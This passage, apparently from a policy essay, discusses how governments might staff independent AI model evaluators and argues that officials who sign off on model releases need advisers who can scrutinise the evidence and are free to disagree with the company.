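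Governments will also need evaluators who don't depend on a company's account of its own model. Their hardest task may be to weigh many pieces of evidence and advise on whether a system is safe enough to release. Those leading this work would benefit from a PhD in alignment or from training in safety assurance like York's. Many of their colleagues, including the engineers who build tests and the officials who negotiate access, would not need a PhD. A government that needs evaluators before 2030 will have to hire people who are already trained, or train them through short programmes and postdoctoral posts.

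A minister, regulator or chief executive can be publicly accountable for a decision to release a model without having a doctorate or being able to reproduce the research behind it. But Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". The person who signs therefore needs advisers who understand the evidence and are free to disagree with the company, and at least some of those advisers should have done research themselves.
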